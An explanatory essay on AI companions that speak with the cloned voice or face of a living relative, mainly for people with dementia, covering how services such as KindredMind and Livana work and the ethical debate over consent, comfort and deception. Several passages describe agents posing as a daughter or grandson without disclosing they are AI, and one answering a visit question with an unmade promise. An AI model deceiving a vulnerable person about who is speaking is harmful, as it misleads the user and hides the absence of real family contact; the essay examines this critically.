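# AI companions that speak with the cloned voice or face of a living relative

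## How these agents work and who uses them

*En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer*, an AFP report published by Blick in September 2026, describes a phone call between an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease and an AI program that plays her grandson Bastien, using his voice. A care assistant hands the phone to the woman, whom AFP calls Mme R., at a care home in south-western France. She says she is very well, asks how he is, and adds proudly that she has paid her taxes and that neither of them owes anything more. This is one of the fixed ideas that came with her illness, and she repeats it many times a day. After about ten minutes she tires of the conversation and gives the phone back.

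A cloned-relative agent is an AI agent that talks with a user using the copied voice or face of a member of the user's family. The relative is alive and has agreed to the copying, which distinguishes these agents from griefbots, AI systems that imitate a particular dead person, and from the cloned voices that fraudsters use. Companies sell cloned-relative agents mainly to families of people with dementia. Some parents have also begun experimenting with copies of themselves for their children.

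The voice donor is the person whose voice or face the software copies, the recipient is the person who talks with the agent, and the arranger is the person or institution that sets it up. In the French case, Mme R. is the recipient, her family and the home's psychologist are the arrangers, and Bastien is the donor, if the voice really is a copy of his. One person often holds two of these roles. Kirstin Thomas, co-founder of the Toronto company KindredMind, lends her voice to the agent that answers her mother's calls and decides what it may talk about. She also benefits from the agent, because she doesn't have to take the calls it answers. The person best placed to judge whether the recipient would mind therefore often has a personal interest in using the agent.

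### A call from start to finish

KindredMind is the best documented of these services. Thomas explained it at length in *The Calls You Can't Answer* (2026), a podcast interview for the American patients' organisation UsAgainstAlzheimer's, and GPTZone's directory of AI products lists the steps in *KindredMind* (2026).

Before the first call, the arranger has to supply a voice sample and some initial facts about the family. According to Thomas, the caregiver provides both by answering questions aloud in one eight-minute session. According to GPTZone, the family also saves the agent's number on the recipient's phone under the caregiver's usual contact name. A mother who taps her daughter's name may then reach either the daughter or the agent, depending on the hours the daughter has set as available.

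The recipient can call the agent when she is anxious, or the agent can call her. Thomas recommends having the agent call in the early evening, when many people with dementia become more agitated (called sundowning). Relatives who use Livana, the program in the French home, can schedule a daily call or start one immediately to distract someone who is upset, according to *Livana Connect*, Voice AI Space's directory entry for the company.

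Speech-recognition software turns the recipient's speech into text. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates a reply from that text, the conversation so far, the family's facts and a set of written rules. In April 2026 GPTZone named the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already old. Thomas gives examples of these facts and rules. She can note on a dashboard that Caden is camping in Algonquin with his girlfriend, and the agent will use this when her mother asks after the kids. If her mother asks for her own mother, who died some thirty years ago, the agent asks for a fond memory or what she loved her mother to bake. The rules bar it from announcing the death or making up an elaborate story. This follows validation therapy, an approach to dementia care in which carers respond to the feeling behind a statement without correcting the facts.

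Thomas says that KindredMind "doesn't concoct new information", but no language model can guarantee that. Although written rules make some replies far more likely than others, the model generates each sentence anew and can give a plausible but false answer when the supplied facts don't cover a question. *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, an article in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, lists such errors, known as hallucinations, among the risks of a similar Korean service.

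The text of the reply then goes to the voice clone, a model that generates new speech in a particular person's voice. The model is trained on many speakers to turn text into speech, and the donor's sample supplies the timbre, accent and rhythm. KindredMind offers 15 languages, partly because some people with dementia return to the language of their childhood. A daughter's clone can therefore speak a language she never learned.

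The language model retains nothing between calls. The agent's memory is a text file outside the model, which the service adds to and includes in the model's input on the next call. Livana's developers advertise that it updates its record of a person's interests as conversations accumulate. At KindredMind, the caregiver edits the file by hand or makes "training calls" to add to it.

After a conversation, the family gets a report. KindredMind's contains a summary, a note on mood and anything that needs doing. During the conversation, words such as "fallen", "hit" and "fire" trigger a text message and a phone call to the caregiver, and families can add their own words. These alerts are useful but crude, because a word list will catch a story about a fireplace and miss a fear described in other words. According to GPTZone, caregivers on the more expensive plans can also listen in silently and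 take over.

Both companies stress that they keep no audio of the recipient. Thomas says that KindredMind never records the person with dementia and deletes the donor's recording once the clone exists, and AFP reports that Livana stores no sound. Livana does send relatives written transcripts, and a family can share a code so that more relatives receive notices of the calls. A resident's words may therefore be on several relatives' phones even if no recording of her is kept.

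Estimates of how much recording a voice clone needs vary. The French AI school aivancity describes a project by the Paris laboratory Kyutai to restore the voices of people who have lost their speech to illness. Kyutai puts the minimum at about ten seconds, which is as long as some voicemail greetings. Commercial services require more. GPTZone gave KindredMind's requirement as 15 minutes in April 2026, whereas Thomas mentioned eight minutes in September. GPTZone also repeats a claim that the clone begins at 72% "fidelity" and reaches 90% after 90 minutes of conversation, but it does not explain what the percentages measure.

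Neither directory gives a reply time. Before the clone can reply, the software has to detect that the speaker has finished, the language model has to begin its answer, and the speech model has to produce its first sounds. Developers shorten the delay by overlapping these steps, so the clone starts speaking while the language model is still generating the rest of the answer. With these recipients, the difficulty is mostly in the first step. Someone with dementia may pause for several seconds to look for a word, and a system tuned for quick answers will interrupt them.

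A copied face also requires pictures or video of the donor, a screen for the recipient, and software that moves the lips and features in time with the speech. It identifies the person even without speech. Fortune (2023) reported how the child psychiatrist Elizabeth Adams tested her nine-year-old daughter on one of Meta's AI characters, which was named Billie but had the face of the celebrity Kendall Jenner. When Adams asked why the character had that name, her daughter said that maybe Jenner didn't want people to know it was her, because she's famous. The girl took the character to be Jenner because of its face, despite the different name.

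### Recorded, scripted and composed speech

A relative's voice can reach a recipient in three forms, and they differ in how much the donor knows about what the recipient hears.

In simulated presence therapy, carers try to calm or engage a person with dementia by playing them a recording in which a relative speaks every word. KindredMind's founders cite this therapy as the model for their service.

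A clone can also read out a text chosen beforehand, so whoever chose it knows exactly which words the listener will hear. *Don't Want to Spend Time With Your Kids?* (Landymore, 2026) describes a much-mocked example. The software engineer Alvin Sng wrote online that his wife had asked him to read a book to their newborn. He offered to play an audiobook, and when she objected that it would not be in his voice, he replied that he could train a voice model. Landymore thought the idea perverse, since a newborn cannot follow the story but can recognise its father's voice.

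When an agent composes its own sentences, nobody sees a reply before the recipient hears it. KindredMind's caregivers can set the facts and the rules, and Thomas advises them to ring the line themselves during the free trial, pose as the parent and throw it "curve balls". This is a sensible check, but it tests only a sample of the agent's behaviour, and caregivers still don't approve the sentences that the parent will later hear.

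The last two forms may sound identical to the listener, and a service can switch from one to the other with an update. Meta has been piloting StoryKit, an app that writes and narrates bedtime stories, according to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026). If a company used a parent's cloned voice in such an app, the child would hear the same voice as before, but the parent would no longer know the story.

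### Four uses

**Livana** has been on trial for several weeks in the secure unit of La Septfontoise, a home in the Tarn-et-Garonne, with seven of its 29 residents who have Alzheimer's. Livana's founder, Nicolas Raulin, had the idea after someone close to him received a diagnosis. The family and the home's psychologist set it up in advance, and the family gives it happy moments from the resident's life. According to Blick, it is used to calm very agitated residents without medication and to help them wait when staff are short. AFP reports no measurements for either use. The home's director, Ghislaine Verines, says that Livana will never replace the professionals.

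It is unclear whether Mme R. heard a clone of her grandson Bastien's voice, though the headlines suggest she did. AFP's French text first refers to "the voice of her grandson", then immediately corrects this to the voice of an AI "qui l'incarne" (that plays him). The Arabic version of the same dispatch, البيان's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يواسي مرضى الزهايمر بأصوات الأحبة* (2026), is more explicit and refers to the grandson's voice generated by AI. In *法國療養院用AI模擬家人聲音 減緩失智長者焦慮及退化*, written for Taiwan's public broadcaster, 游 (2026) describes an AI voice trained on information that the family provided, which could mean recordings or anecdotes. The product can imitate a relative, as Voice AI Space lists a voice that buyers can personalise "to sound like a family member". But AFP's account is equally consistent with a stock young man's voice that uses Bastien's name and draws on family memories. In that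 account, nobody tells Mme R. that she is talking to an AI. 游 describes the aim as giving her the reassuring feeling that her family is close by.

**KindredMind** answers calls in the caregiver's cloned voice, whether a parent rings ten times a day or sixty, according to the company's website. Its founder, Thomas, built it after her mother, who has frontotemporal and vascular dementia, phoned during a dance recital. Thomas left the theatre, missed her daughter on stage, and began to wonder how she could be in two places at once. She says she still visits her mother almost every day and calls the agent "a bridge" for the calls she cannot take. She also says her mother now rings less often, but this is her own observation of one person.

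Thomas does not tell her mother that the voice is an AI, but other customers can decide differently. The caregiver defines what the loved one is told, according to the product directory entry topai.tools' *What is KindredMind?*. Families also set the boundaries and adjust the answers over time, according to Made in CA's *AI Caregiving Tools*, a guide to Canadian products. Instead of the clone, a family can choose an "assistant" that says Kirstin is in a meeting and will call back in an hour. Thomas thinks this is the right option for people with mild cognitive impairment, because they would know that the clone was not their daughter.

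The price limits how much of a caregiver's work the service can take over. The cheapest plan costs 179 Canadian dollars a month and, according to GPTZone, includes 200 minutes. That allows 40 seconds a call at ten calls a day, and under seven seconds at sixty. A family with the problem the website describes would soon need a larger plan or have to use the agent only during the worst hours.

**A.I.ways Call**, in South Korea, differs from both in what it discloses. The app tells users that they are speaking with an AI service. The advertising agency Daehong created it with Bobath Memorial Hospital as a social campaign for people in the early stages of dementia. Branding in Asia's *‘A.I.ways Call’ Uses AI to Keep Dementia Patients Connected via Family Voices* reports that the program learns the caregiver's voice patterns and usual topics, and Campaign Asia writes that it recreates familiar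 family voices. After each call, caregivers receive a summary and a prompt to ring back themselves. A pilot study by Ewha Womans University's communication department found about 70% fewer expressions of anxiety after use, among people who had been told they were speaking with an AI. Neither magazine gives the number of participants or mentions a comparison group, and the figure reached the public through Daehong's campaign.

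Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent a year on business trips, wanted to stay present for her 15-year-old son. She set up a custom version of ChatGPT, gave it documents about her values and house rules along with screenshots of their text messages, and told him to ask it for advice. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he asked it how to persuade his mother to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago. The chatbot's answer began "Your mom very much values new experiences". Baldeo first felt she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", but on reflection she found it clever.

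The headlines call this chatbot a clone, but neither Landymore nor Tech Times UK mentions a copied voice or face. It was a clone in the sense that it imitated the mother's opinions and way of reasoning. Even that imitation was partial, since the quoted line refers to her in the third person. Her son knew what the chatbot was and who had made it, and he used it as one might use a well-informed aunt. It is not a cloned-relative agent by the definition above, but it shows how much of a relative a family can copy without a voice.

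### What recipients can decide, and what makes them vulnerable

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, remember and weigh the information a decision requires, and to communicate a choice. It is judged separately for each decision, at the time the decision is made. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 tests for the same four abilities. A diagnosis alone does not show whether someone has capacity. A woman with Alzheimer's may be able to decide whether she wants to talk on the phone this afternoon but unable to decide whether a company should keep transcripts of what she says, and she may make either decision better in the morning than at dusk.

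When her interviewer raised deception, Thomas replied that her mother could not understand an explanation about AI, retain it or make an informed decision on it. Those are three of the four parts of the test, and she may well be right about her mother. But she describes no assessment besides her own, and her answer does not apply to every customer. GPTZone recommends KindredMind for people in the mild or moderate stages who can still use a phone on their own. Some of them could presumably understand the sentence "this is a computer that sounds like your daughter" and remember it long enough to say yes or no. Under the English Act that can be enough, because retaining the information only briefly does not by itself make a person unable to decide.

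When someone cannot give legally valid consent, their assent, or expressed willingness, still counts, and carers look for it in conduct as much as in words. Alzheimer Society of Canada's *Conseils pour rendre les appels téléphoniques plus faciles*, a sheet of advice on phoning people with a neurocognitive disorder, suggests asking them when they like to be called and whether they would rather have calls arranged in advance. Mme R. took the phone, talked for ten minutes and handed it back, and a good carer would read all three actions as signals. But it was Bastien she was willing to talk to. The psychologist Léa Vecchioni, who studies how older people in a Paris hospital respond to robots, told 游 that some patients are fascinated, some do not care and some plainly reject the machines. They can reject a robot because they can see that it is one, but a person who hears a voice on the phone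 under a grandson's name cannot see that it comes from a machine, so they have no such chance to reject it.

Dementia makes it harder for a person to check who is speaking. She may not remember whether she had the same conversation an hour ago, or notice that her daughter's answers are oddly vague. It also leaves her dependent on people who have little time. *The friend she needs to call* (Tober, 2026), which draws on research in Ottawa care homes, describes a resident, Margaret, who wakes every morning wanting to phone a childhood friend who has been dead for twenty years, and a support worker who has eleven other residents to see before lunch. Tober was testing AI companions that people talk to aloud, and participants told them things they no longer felt comfortable telling busy staff. She calls for clear consent processes and honesty that the device is not a person. Such confidences are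 a problem for services that report to relatives, because what a resident says to the companion may be emailed to her son the same day.

A lonely older person with a sound mind, by contrast, can understand that an AI is calling and want the call anyway. But they lack alternatives, which makes a poor service hard to give up, and there may be no one around to notice if it starts to go wrong. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* describes Naver Cloud's Talking Buddy, a South Korean service that calls tens of thousands of older people every day, many of them living alone, to ask how they are and remind them to take their medicines. It doesn't imitate a relative, so some of what a cloned-relative agent provides is evidently available without the clone.

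Children are still developing the understanding that people with dementia lose, and they develop it unevenly. Adams's daughter, at nine, could talk sensibly about fame but did not consider that Billie might be a program. Baldeo's son, at 15, understood his mother's chatbot well enough to use it for his own purposes. Age is only a rough guide, though. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, warns in Fortune that AI companions pose most risk to teenagers with depression, anxiety, social difficulties or isolation, and to those without support in the real world. Children also have fewer protectors in this setting than one might assume, because the parent who would normally consent on their behalf is likely to be the voice donor and the arranger as well.

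Acute illness differs from all of these because it usually passes. A patient who is delirious after an operation or heavily sedated may lose capacity for days and then recover it. Staff can therefore often delay the decision, or ask before a planned operation whether the patient would want to hear a daughter's cloned voice on waking. A patient who recovers can also find out what the family did and object to it.

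## Three views on whether an agent should speak as a relative

Most of the argument about cloned-relative agents concerns one situation. A mother with dementia rings her daughter many times a day, the daughter cannot answer every call, and software could answer in the daughter's voice. Some people think the comfort this gives is reason enough to do it. Others think nobody should use a relative's voice this way even if it works, and a third group would allow it under conditions. Those who argue from comfort mostly build these services or look after someone who might use one, so they have this situation in mind. The philosophical arguments for the other two views come from writing about care robots and about digital copies of people in general, and they need some adjusting before they apply to this case.

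### Comfort as a sufficient reason

In *The Two Places I Couldn't Be*, an essay for other caregivers, KindredMind founder Thomas describes a Tuesday on which her mother called her ten times before lunch. Thomas lives twenty minutes away and holds power of attorney for her mother's personal care, so neglect doesn't explain the calls. Her mother forgets each call within minutes and loses the reassurance it gave her, so the fear returns at full strength and she calls again. Thomas calls this the "anxiety reset". She used to think she needed to try harder, until she saw that no amount of effort would make the reassurance last.

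From experiences like this, defenders of the clone reason roughly as follows:

1. A person with dementia who rings again and again is frightened, and wants reassurance from someone she trusts.
2. Her carer cannot answer every call, and trying to do so wears the carer out.
3. The carer's familiar voice reassures her, even when software chooses the words.
4. The other ways of dealing with the calls leave her frightened, sedate her or cut her off.
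5. People who can relieve such fear at little cost to anyone should do so. Therefore the agent should answer, in the carer's voice.

The claim about fear has some support in psychiatry. *Behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia and their management* (Kar, 2009) reviews several explanations of agitation and repeated requests. One is that they result from a need that the patient cannot express and the carer does not see or cannot meet. Thomas likewise tells UsAgainstAlzheimer's that the calls are a need to meet rather than a behaviour to manage. But Kar also describes a rival explanation, that patients learn problem behaviours because carers reward them with attention. If that is right, an agent that answers every call warmly could produce more calls. Thomas reports the opposite in her mother, and the two explanations may well hold for different people.

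Nobody seriously disputes that the calls exhaust carers. When Thomas was at high school, she and her mother would come home to hundreds of calls from her grandmother, who also had dementia, and her mother eventually passed the job of answering to Thomas. She says the hard part is giving the same answer for the twentieth time as if it were the first, because the caller hears any impatience. *A tireless friend in dementia care* (2025), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, also describes how repetition drains carers and reduces the depth of care they can give. Thomas adds a moral argument from the philosopher Eva Kittay, that people who care for a dependent person are themselves owed care, which Kittay calls *doulia*. On this view, the daughter's sleep and her own child's dance recital count in favour of the agent, alongside the mother's calm.

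Thomas considered the alternatives before she built anything. Voicemail doesn't help her mother, who forgets that she called and that nobody answered but stays afraid. Many families take the phone away, which Thomas says the Alzheimer's Association describes as removing a lifeline. Others medicate the anxiety. Kar's review supports her objection to this, since it favours trying measures without drugs first and keeping drugs for emergencies or for symptoms that do not respond. She also rejects scheduled calls and a care worker who rings with a script, arguing that all these options protect her own time "at the expense of [her mother's] experience". She dismisses the care worker too quickly, because her mother would still be talking to a person who was kind to her.

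The idea that a relative's voice can stand in for the relative dates from about 1995, when Woods and Ashley described simulated presence therapy in the journal *Geriatric Nursing*. A family member recorded one side of a telephone conversation about happy memories, and staff played the tape to the patient. Kar describes the same method, with pauses for the patient to answer the relative's questions. Forgetting makes repeated calls hard on carers, but it helps here, because a patient who does not remember the tape can hear it again as a new call. However, if she uses a pause to say that her chest hurts, the tape cannot respond, and the recording of her son talking about the summer holidays keeps playing. An agent can respond to her, but the trials since the 1990s have mostly tested recordings.

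Simulated presence accounts for the agent's use of a relative's voice, and validation accounts for what the agent says. Validation is the practice of responding to a person's feelings instead of correcting their facts, and Thomas credits it to Naomi Feil, who developed it in the 1960s. A woman who asks about her long-dead mother and is told that she has died grieves each time as if it were news, and Thomas thinks her own mother could ask fifty times in a day. Many carers who are comfortable with validation would hesitate to tell a therapeutic lie, an untruth told for the person's own good. Validation alone doesn't support cloning, however, because a nurse can practise it in her own voice and under her own name.

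The argument shows that a frightened caller is better off with some answer than with voicemail, but to justify a clone, it must also show that the relative's voice does something that a kind stranger's voice, or an openly artificial one, does not. KindredMind itself offers an assistant that does not pretend to be the daughter, and Naver's daily calls in South Korea imitate nobody. Thomas, who sells the service, relies on her own mother's case as evidence that the voice makes the difference.

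*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its studies found that a familiar cloned voice was not enough to make an artificial character seem socially continuous with the original speaker, and that it made listeners more aware of the mismatch between the voice and the character. The researchers advise designers to treat such a voice as a "weak identity cue". But a phone call has no visible body for the voice to clash with, and a person with dementia may be less alert to signs of artificiality, so the result is stronger evidence against giving a robot a relative's voice than against using a cloned voice on the phone. *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) reports a pilot of such calls with older people generally, not only those with dementia.

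### Why a relative's voice might be off limits

The main argument on the other side predates usable voice cloning. *In the hands of machines* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, is about robot pets and nursing robots. The Sparrows argue that most of us want to be loved and looked after, not merely to believe that we are. A machine cannot love anyone, so a person who feels cared for by one has a false belief about it and still lacks what she wants. They conclude that this kind of comfort does not really improve her life.

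They support the first step with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give its user convincing experiences of a much better life. Most people say they would not swap their real life for it. That suggests they want the world to be a certain way, and would not be satisfied if it only seemed so.

The Sparrows also argue that the false belief is a harm, because someone who does not know her real situation cannot act to get what she wants. A mother who thinks her son talks to her every morning, for example, has no reason to ask him to ring. They add that whoever sets out to deceive her, even for her happiness, treats her as an object to manage. They concede that happiness is better than sadness when other things are equal, but think other things are rarely equal in these cases.

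This argument fits a cloned relative less well than it fits a robot. The owner of a robot pet is wrong if she thinks it is fond of her, whereas Thomas's mother is right that her daughter loves her and wrong only in thinking that her daughter is on the line now. But her mistake is about the person whose attention she most wants, and the software causes it by copying that person. A defender of the clone can say that it conveys a love that really exists. The Sparrows would presumably reply that the mother wants her daughter to listen to her, and that no one is listening when she talks to the clone.

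*Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) challenges the view that a woman with severe dementia loses nothing if she cannot tell an agent from her relative. It describes an imaginary windowless nursing home run entirely by robots. Machines wash and feed the residents, screens show them famous gardens, and the rooms are full of conversation and laughter as they chat with robot companions. No outsider has entered the building for five years. Sparrow grants that these residents might be happier than they would be in an ordinary home with overworked and sometimes curt staff, but he still calls the place a dystopia.

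Sparrow's reason is a theory of what makes a life go well. He favours an objective list theory, on which some goods, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain, make a life better whatever the person feels or wants. He denies that happiness is all that matters, because a home could then do its job by keeping its residents on a morphine drip. He also rejects getting what one wants as the measure, because people in miserable conditions learn to want less. To the list he adds recognition and respect. Recognition means that others acknowledge one as a particular person and a valued member of a community. Respect means that others give one's aims the same weight as anyone else's. He thinks only people can provide these goods, because a machine has no inner life and is not vulnerable as we are. A person with severe dementia lives better when she has them, he writes, whether or not she is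 aware of them.

Many readers will reject the theory at this point, because it is hard to see how something makes a woman's life better *for her* if it makes no difference to anything she will ever feel or notice. Even a reader who accepts the theory should notice how extreme the example is. Nobody visits Sparrow's residents, whereas Thomas's mother sees her daughter nearly every day. An agent would remove little recognition from her life by taking calls nobody could have answered, but a good deal by taking over the Sunday call.

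Sparrow expects the second outcome. In the 2006 paper, he and Linda Sparrow distinguish machines that add to the work of staff from machines that replace staff, and predict that care homes will inevitably use machines as replacements. Wages made up 75 to 80% of running costs in Australian high-care homes at the time, so managers had a strong reason to cut hours. Families pay no wages for their own phone calls, but they are short of time, which creates a similar pressure to let the companion replace those calls.

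In *The hidden dangers of AI voice assistants in elder care*, Kuo (2026) describes a lonely 82-year-old woman who began to smile again and told everyone that she spoke with her son every morning. She was speaking to an AI voice assistant that he had installed on her phone. Kuo, a doctoral student who helps to run a day-care centre for older adults, does not say whether the assistant copied the son's voice, but the mother believed it was him. Kuo proposes that the software detect slower speech or repeated complaints of tiredness and alert the son, so that he calls her himself. The researcher Julian De Freitas, whose concerns Harvard summarises for business readers, worries that such a substitution may lead older people to see themselves as burdens who do not deserve human company.

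Families delegate duties all the time, and few people think a son wrongs his mother by paying a carer to sit with her. But a clone hides the delegation. A mother who meets the paid carer can complain that her son never comes, and the complaint may work. If she believes he calls every day, she has no reason to complain, and the summaries on his phone show him that she is content. Thomas says she would count it as a failure if people used her service to replace themselves. She has no obvious way to prevent that, since a subscriber who answers no calls at all is still a good customer commercially.

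One company in the same business, inTouch, refuses to copy relatives. Joseph Cox (2025) tested its service for the technology news site 404 Media in *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*. For $29.90 a month, inTouch calls an older person every day, chats in a generic voice about topics the family has suggested, and sends the family a summary with a note on mood. The company advises customers to explain the calls to their parent beforehand. Its founder, Vassili Le Moigne, told Cox that inTouch had refused to offer a family member's voice "because we thought this wouldn't be right".

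He gave no further argument, so his refusal adds little to the philosophical debate, but it is interesting because he has so much in common with Thomas. He built the service to look after his own mother, who was 88 and lived far away, and he flies to see her every two weeks. He too says he wants to complement family calls and never replace them. He evidently thinks one can meet the need for a daily call without pretending to be the son.

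Cox's mother thought the AI's calls sounded like an automated cold call, and said she would feel "terrible" if her own child used the service. Hongtu Chen of Harvard Medical School told Cox that family conversations draw on decades of shared memories and private jokes, and that an AI substitute may seem hollow or even alienating. These objections apply to any AI that calls on a family's behalf. A clone might sound less like a cold call, but it would not address the mother's main complaint, that her children were not bothered to phone.

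### Permission with conditions

In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who write on the ethics of technology, look for a position on digital duplicates that people with very different moral views could accept. They define these duplicates as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people", as quoted in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which applies their work to Holocaust testimony. An agent that speaks with a relative's cloned voice or face fits this definition because it copies only some of the relative and produces its replies without the relative's control.

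Under their "minimally viable permissibility principle", making and using the duplicate is permissible if five conditions hold: informed consent to its creation and continuing use, at least some positive value, transparency towards the people who deal with it, appropriate reduction of risk, and no reason to think that the situation requires the real person's presence. The name comes from the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth releasing.

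Danaher and Nyholm do not rule out a duplicate that fails a condition, since it might be acceptable on some other ground. Even a duplicate that meets every condition might be a bad idea, and they think the risks of duplicates are significant and hard to mitigate.

In a hypothetical case, a mother with moderate Alzheimer's disease who lives alone wakes at two in the morning and calls her daughter. The daughter, who has work the next day, has cloned her own voice, and at night an agent answers as her without saying that it is an AI.

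**Consent** here means the consent of the person being copied. She must know who is copying her and why. She should be able to try the duplicate before anyone else meets it and to withdraw her consent at any time, and any change in its form or use requires fresh consent. Most of this is easy to satisfy here because the daughter set the agent up herself, but changes are harder. If the company replaces the language model, the agent may start to talk differently in her voice, and an update notice hardly amounts to asking for her consent. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* raises the more radical possibility that nobody can truly consent to duplication, just as nobody can truly consent to be a slave. That seems far-fetched for a daughter who can close her account. A more practical worry is that the consent condition leaves out the mother, who will spend the night talking to the agent and whose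 side is considered only under transparency.

**Positive value** is easy to show because Danaher and Nyholm require little. The value may go to the person copied, to others or to both, but it must count as value from an objective standpoint, which a fraudster's profit does not. The agent meets this condition by letting the daughter sleep, even if Sparrow is right that her mother's comfort is no real benefit. The daughter still misses part of what a call would give her. Danaher and Nyholm point out that some of the good in a relationship comes only from taking part in it, and in the morning she will have only a summary of the agent's conversation with her mother.

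The agent fails on **transparency** because the mother does not know she is talking to a duplicate. People must know this, partly because they will otherwise trust the duplicate as they trust the person, and partly because so many people believe that contact with a machine is worth less. The daughter could have the agent open each call by explaining that it is a computer with her voice, much as A.I.ways Call does. But her mother might forget the explanation halfway through, and it is unclear whether having heard it is enough. Danaher and Nyholm touch on dementia when they discuss people who talk to duplicates of themselves. They think the sound and cautious course is not to use a duplicate if the person cannot grasp the difference between herself and the copy. At least as much caution seems warranted when the copy is of the person's daughter.

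**Reducing the risks** is the condition that Danaher and Nyholm expect duplicates to have the most trouble meeting, because digital copies spread easily and are hard to destroy. A stolen clone of the daughter's voice would be most dangerous in a call to her mother, who is used to trusting it. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* mentions codewords between family members as a protection, but a codeword is of limited use to someone who forgets it. KindredMind's own calls carry risks too. Thomas recounts with satisfaction that when her mother asked whether she was coming on Sunday, KindredMind said yes in Thomas's voice. Since Thomas visits almost every day, the answer was probably true. If a daughter visited less regularly, the same answer would be a promise she never made and might not hear about until Sunday had passed. By default, Danaher and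 Nyholm would have whoever has the most control over a harm deal with it. For a stolen clone that is the company, and for the promises it is probably the daughter, who can read the transcripts and write the rules.

The last question is **real presence**. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a busy man who sends his duplicate to chat with his spouse every evening. They find this wrong because the value of the conversation lies in *his* listening, and sending a copy signals that he does not care. A daughter who used her clone for the weekly long talk with her mother would be doing much the same. The night calls are harder to judge. Nobody can have a duty to wake up six times a night for years, and a daughter who turns off her phone has not wronged her mother. But one of those calls may come after a fall, or on the night when her mother is dying, and then her mother does need her. The agent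 has already answered by the time anyone knows which kind of call it is, though alerts help if they catch the right words.

Danaher and Nyholm admit that customs affect the answer. In ancient Rome, families paid mourners to attend funerals as a mark of respect. Clones may one day carry a similar meaning, though Danaher and Nyholm think people could equally become less tolerant of them.

So the principle does not permit the night calls as described. They clearly fail on transparency, and it is uncertain whether they pass on risk and presence. Danaher and Nyholm also allow readers to treat permissibility as a matter of degree. On that reading, the daughter could keep the agent and make the calls much more acceptable by having it introduce itself honestly, promise nothing, and wake her for anything out of the ordinary. With those changes, though, the agent might no longer calm her mother.

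Hurshman, Voinea, Nyholm and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a more flexible scheme in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*. They judge each use by its potential harm and by whether the means are proportionate to the purpose, with four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value may differ between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. A care home could argue that calming a terrified resident justifies less transparency than a film studio owes its audience. Someone else could equally argue that the resident is owed more transparency because she cannot protect herself. The scheme gives both sides common terms but does not determine how much weight each value should have.

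### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about a fact researchers could test, which is whether a daughter's cloned voice calms her mother better than another warm voice does. If it does not, the argument from comfort still supports having an agent answer the phone, but not cloning anyone's voice, and Le Moigne has the better design. If it does, Thomas's case becomes much stronger. Sparrow's case barely changes, because he never denied that people might be happy with machines.

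All three views are concerned with whether families visit and call less once they have an agent. Thomas says that would be a failure, Sparrow thinks the economics lead to agents replacing visits and calls, and Danaher and Nyholm's conditions on risk and presence both depend on whether it happens. A count of real calls and visits before and after a family subscribes would be better evidence than the founders' assurances. The same records would show whether anxious calls become rarer, as Thomas observed, or more frequent, as one would expect if people learn to call because someone always answers.

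No trial can show whether a false belief harms a person who will never discover it. The disagreement is about what well-being is, which philosophers have long debated without settling.

A related dispute concerns what to do when someone cannot understand that she is talking to software. Thomas treats this as a reason not to tell her mother, while Danaher and Nyholm treat a very similar inability as a reason not to use the duplicate. The answer depends largely on why people should be told. If the purpose is to let them choose, there is little point in telling someone who can no longer make the choice. If it is to protect them from misplaced trust, those who cannot understand the explanation need protection most, and the only way left to provide it is to keep the clone away from them. A Chinese draft regulation took a similar approach, proposing to ban services that imitate an older user's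 relatives.

The three views also differ on what a daughter owes her mother. Thomas thinks she owes her freedom from fear, as far as she can manage it, which software can help provide. For Sparrow, and in some situations for Danaher and Nyholm, part of what she owes is her own attention, which by definition only she can give. Most people probably believe both, and would accept software for the sixtieth call of the day but not for the call on a birthday.

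The Sparrows proposed asking older people, which can be done without first settling these disagreements. They suggested deliberative polling, in which a representative group spends time with experts from both sides before it votes. They also insisted that the question be fair. Asking whether people would prefer a robot to nothing misrepresents the choice, because the alternatives include better-paid human care or shorter visits from a person. Thomas's list of alternatives would fail that test because most of them amount to silence. A fair poll on clones would also offer an openly artificial caller and a night-time phone line with human staff. Sparrow later warned that even a free choice can be a poor guide when engineers have decided which options exist. Still, many people in the early stages of dementia could understand the question and say what they would want later. Their answers would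 be better evidence of their wishes than a daughter's guess once they can no longer say.

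## Whether the user is deceived, and whether that is wrong

Anyone asking a person in the early stages of dementia whether she would accept an AI companion with a relative's cloned voice or face would have to explain what she might come to believe. She could be wrong about several things at once, and some mistakes matter more than others.

The woman in Kuo's article thought that her son asked about her day each morning, reminded her to take her medication and listened to her stories. Someone in her position could hold four false beliefs:

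1. This is my son.
2. He is on the line now.
3. He remembers what I told him yesterday.
4. He will visit.

In simulated presence therapy, a woman who hears a recording of her son and thinks he is speaking to her now is mistaken only about the time, because he did say the words. If she believes the same thing when she hears an AI companion that uses his cloned voice, she is also mistaken about who is speaking.

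The belief that he remembers may do the most practical damage. If she tells the companion that her chest hurts, she will think her son knows, and she may not tell anyone else. Her belief is close to the truth if he reads the summary of the call, but if he doesn't, nobody in the family knows about the pain. The belief that he will visit is different because it may be true, and she will find out if it isn't.

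Correcting one of these beliefs can leave the others in place. A woman with dementia who knows that a computer is talking may still assume that her son will hear what she said. Her mistakes can also mislead people who don't have dementia. A neighbour or doctor who hears from her that her son rings every morning will worry about her less.

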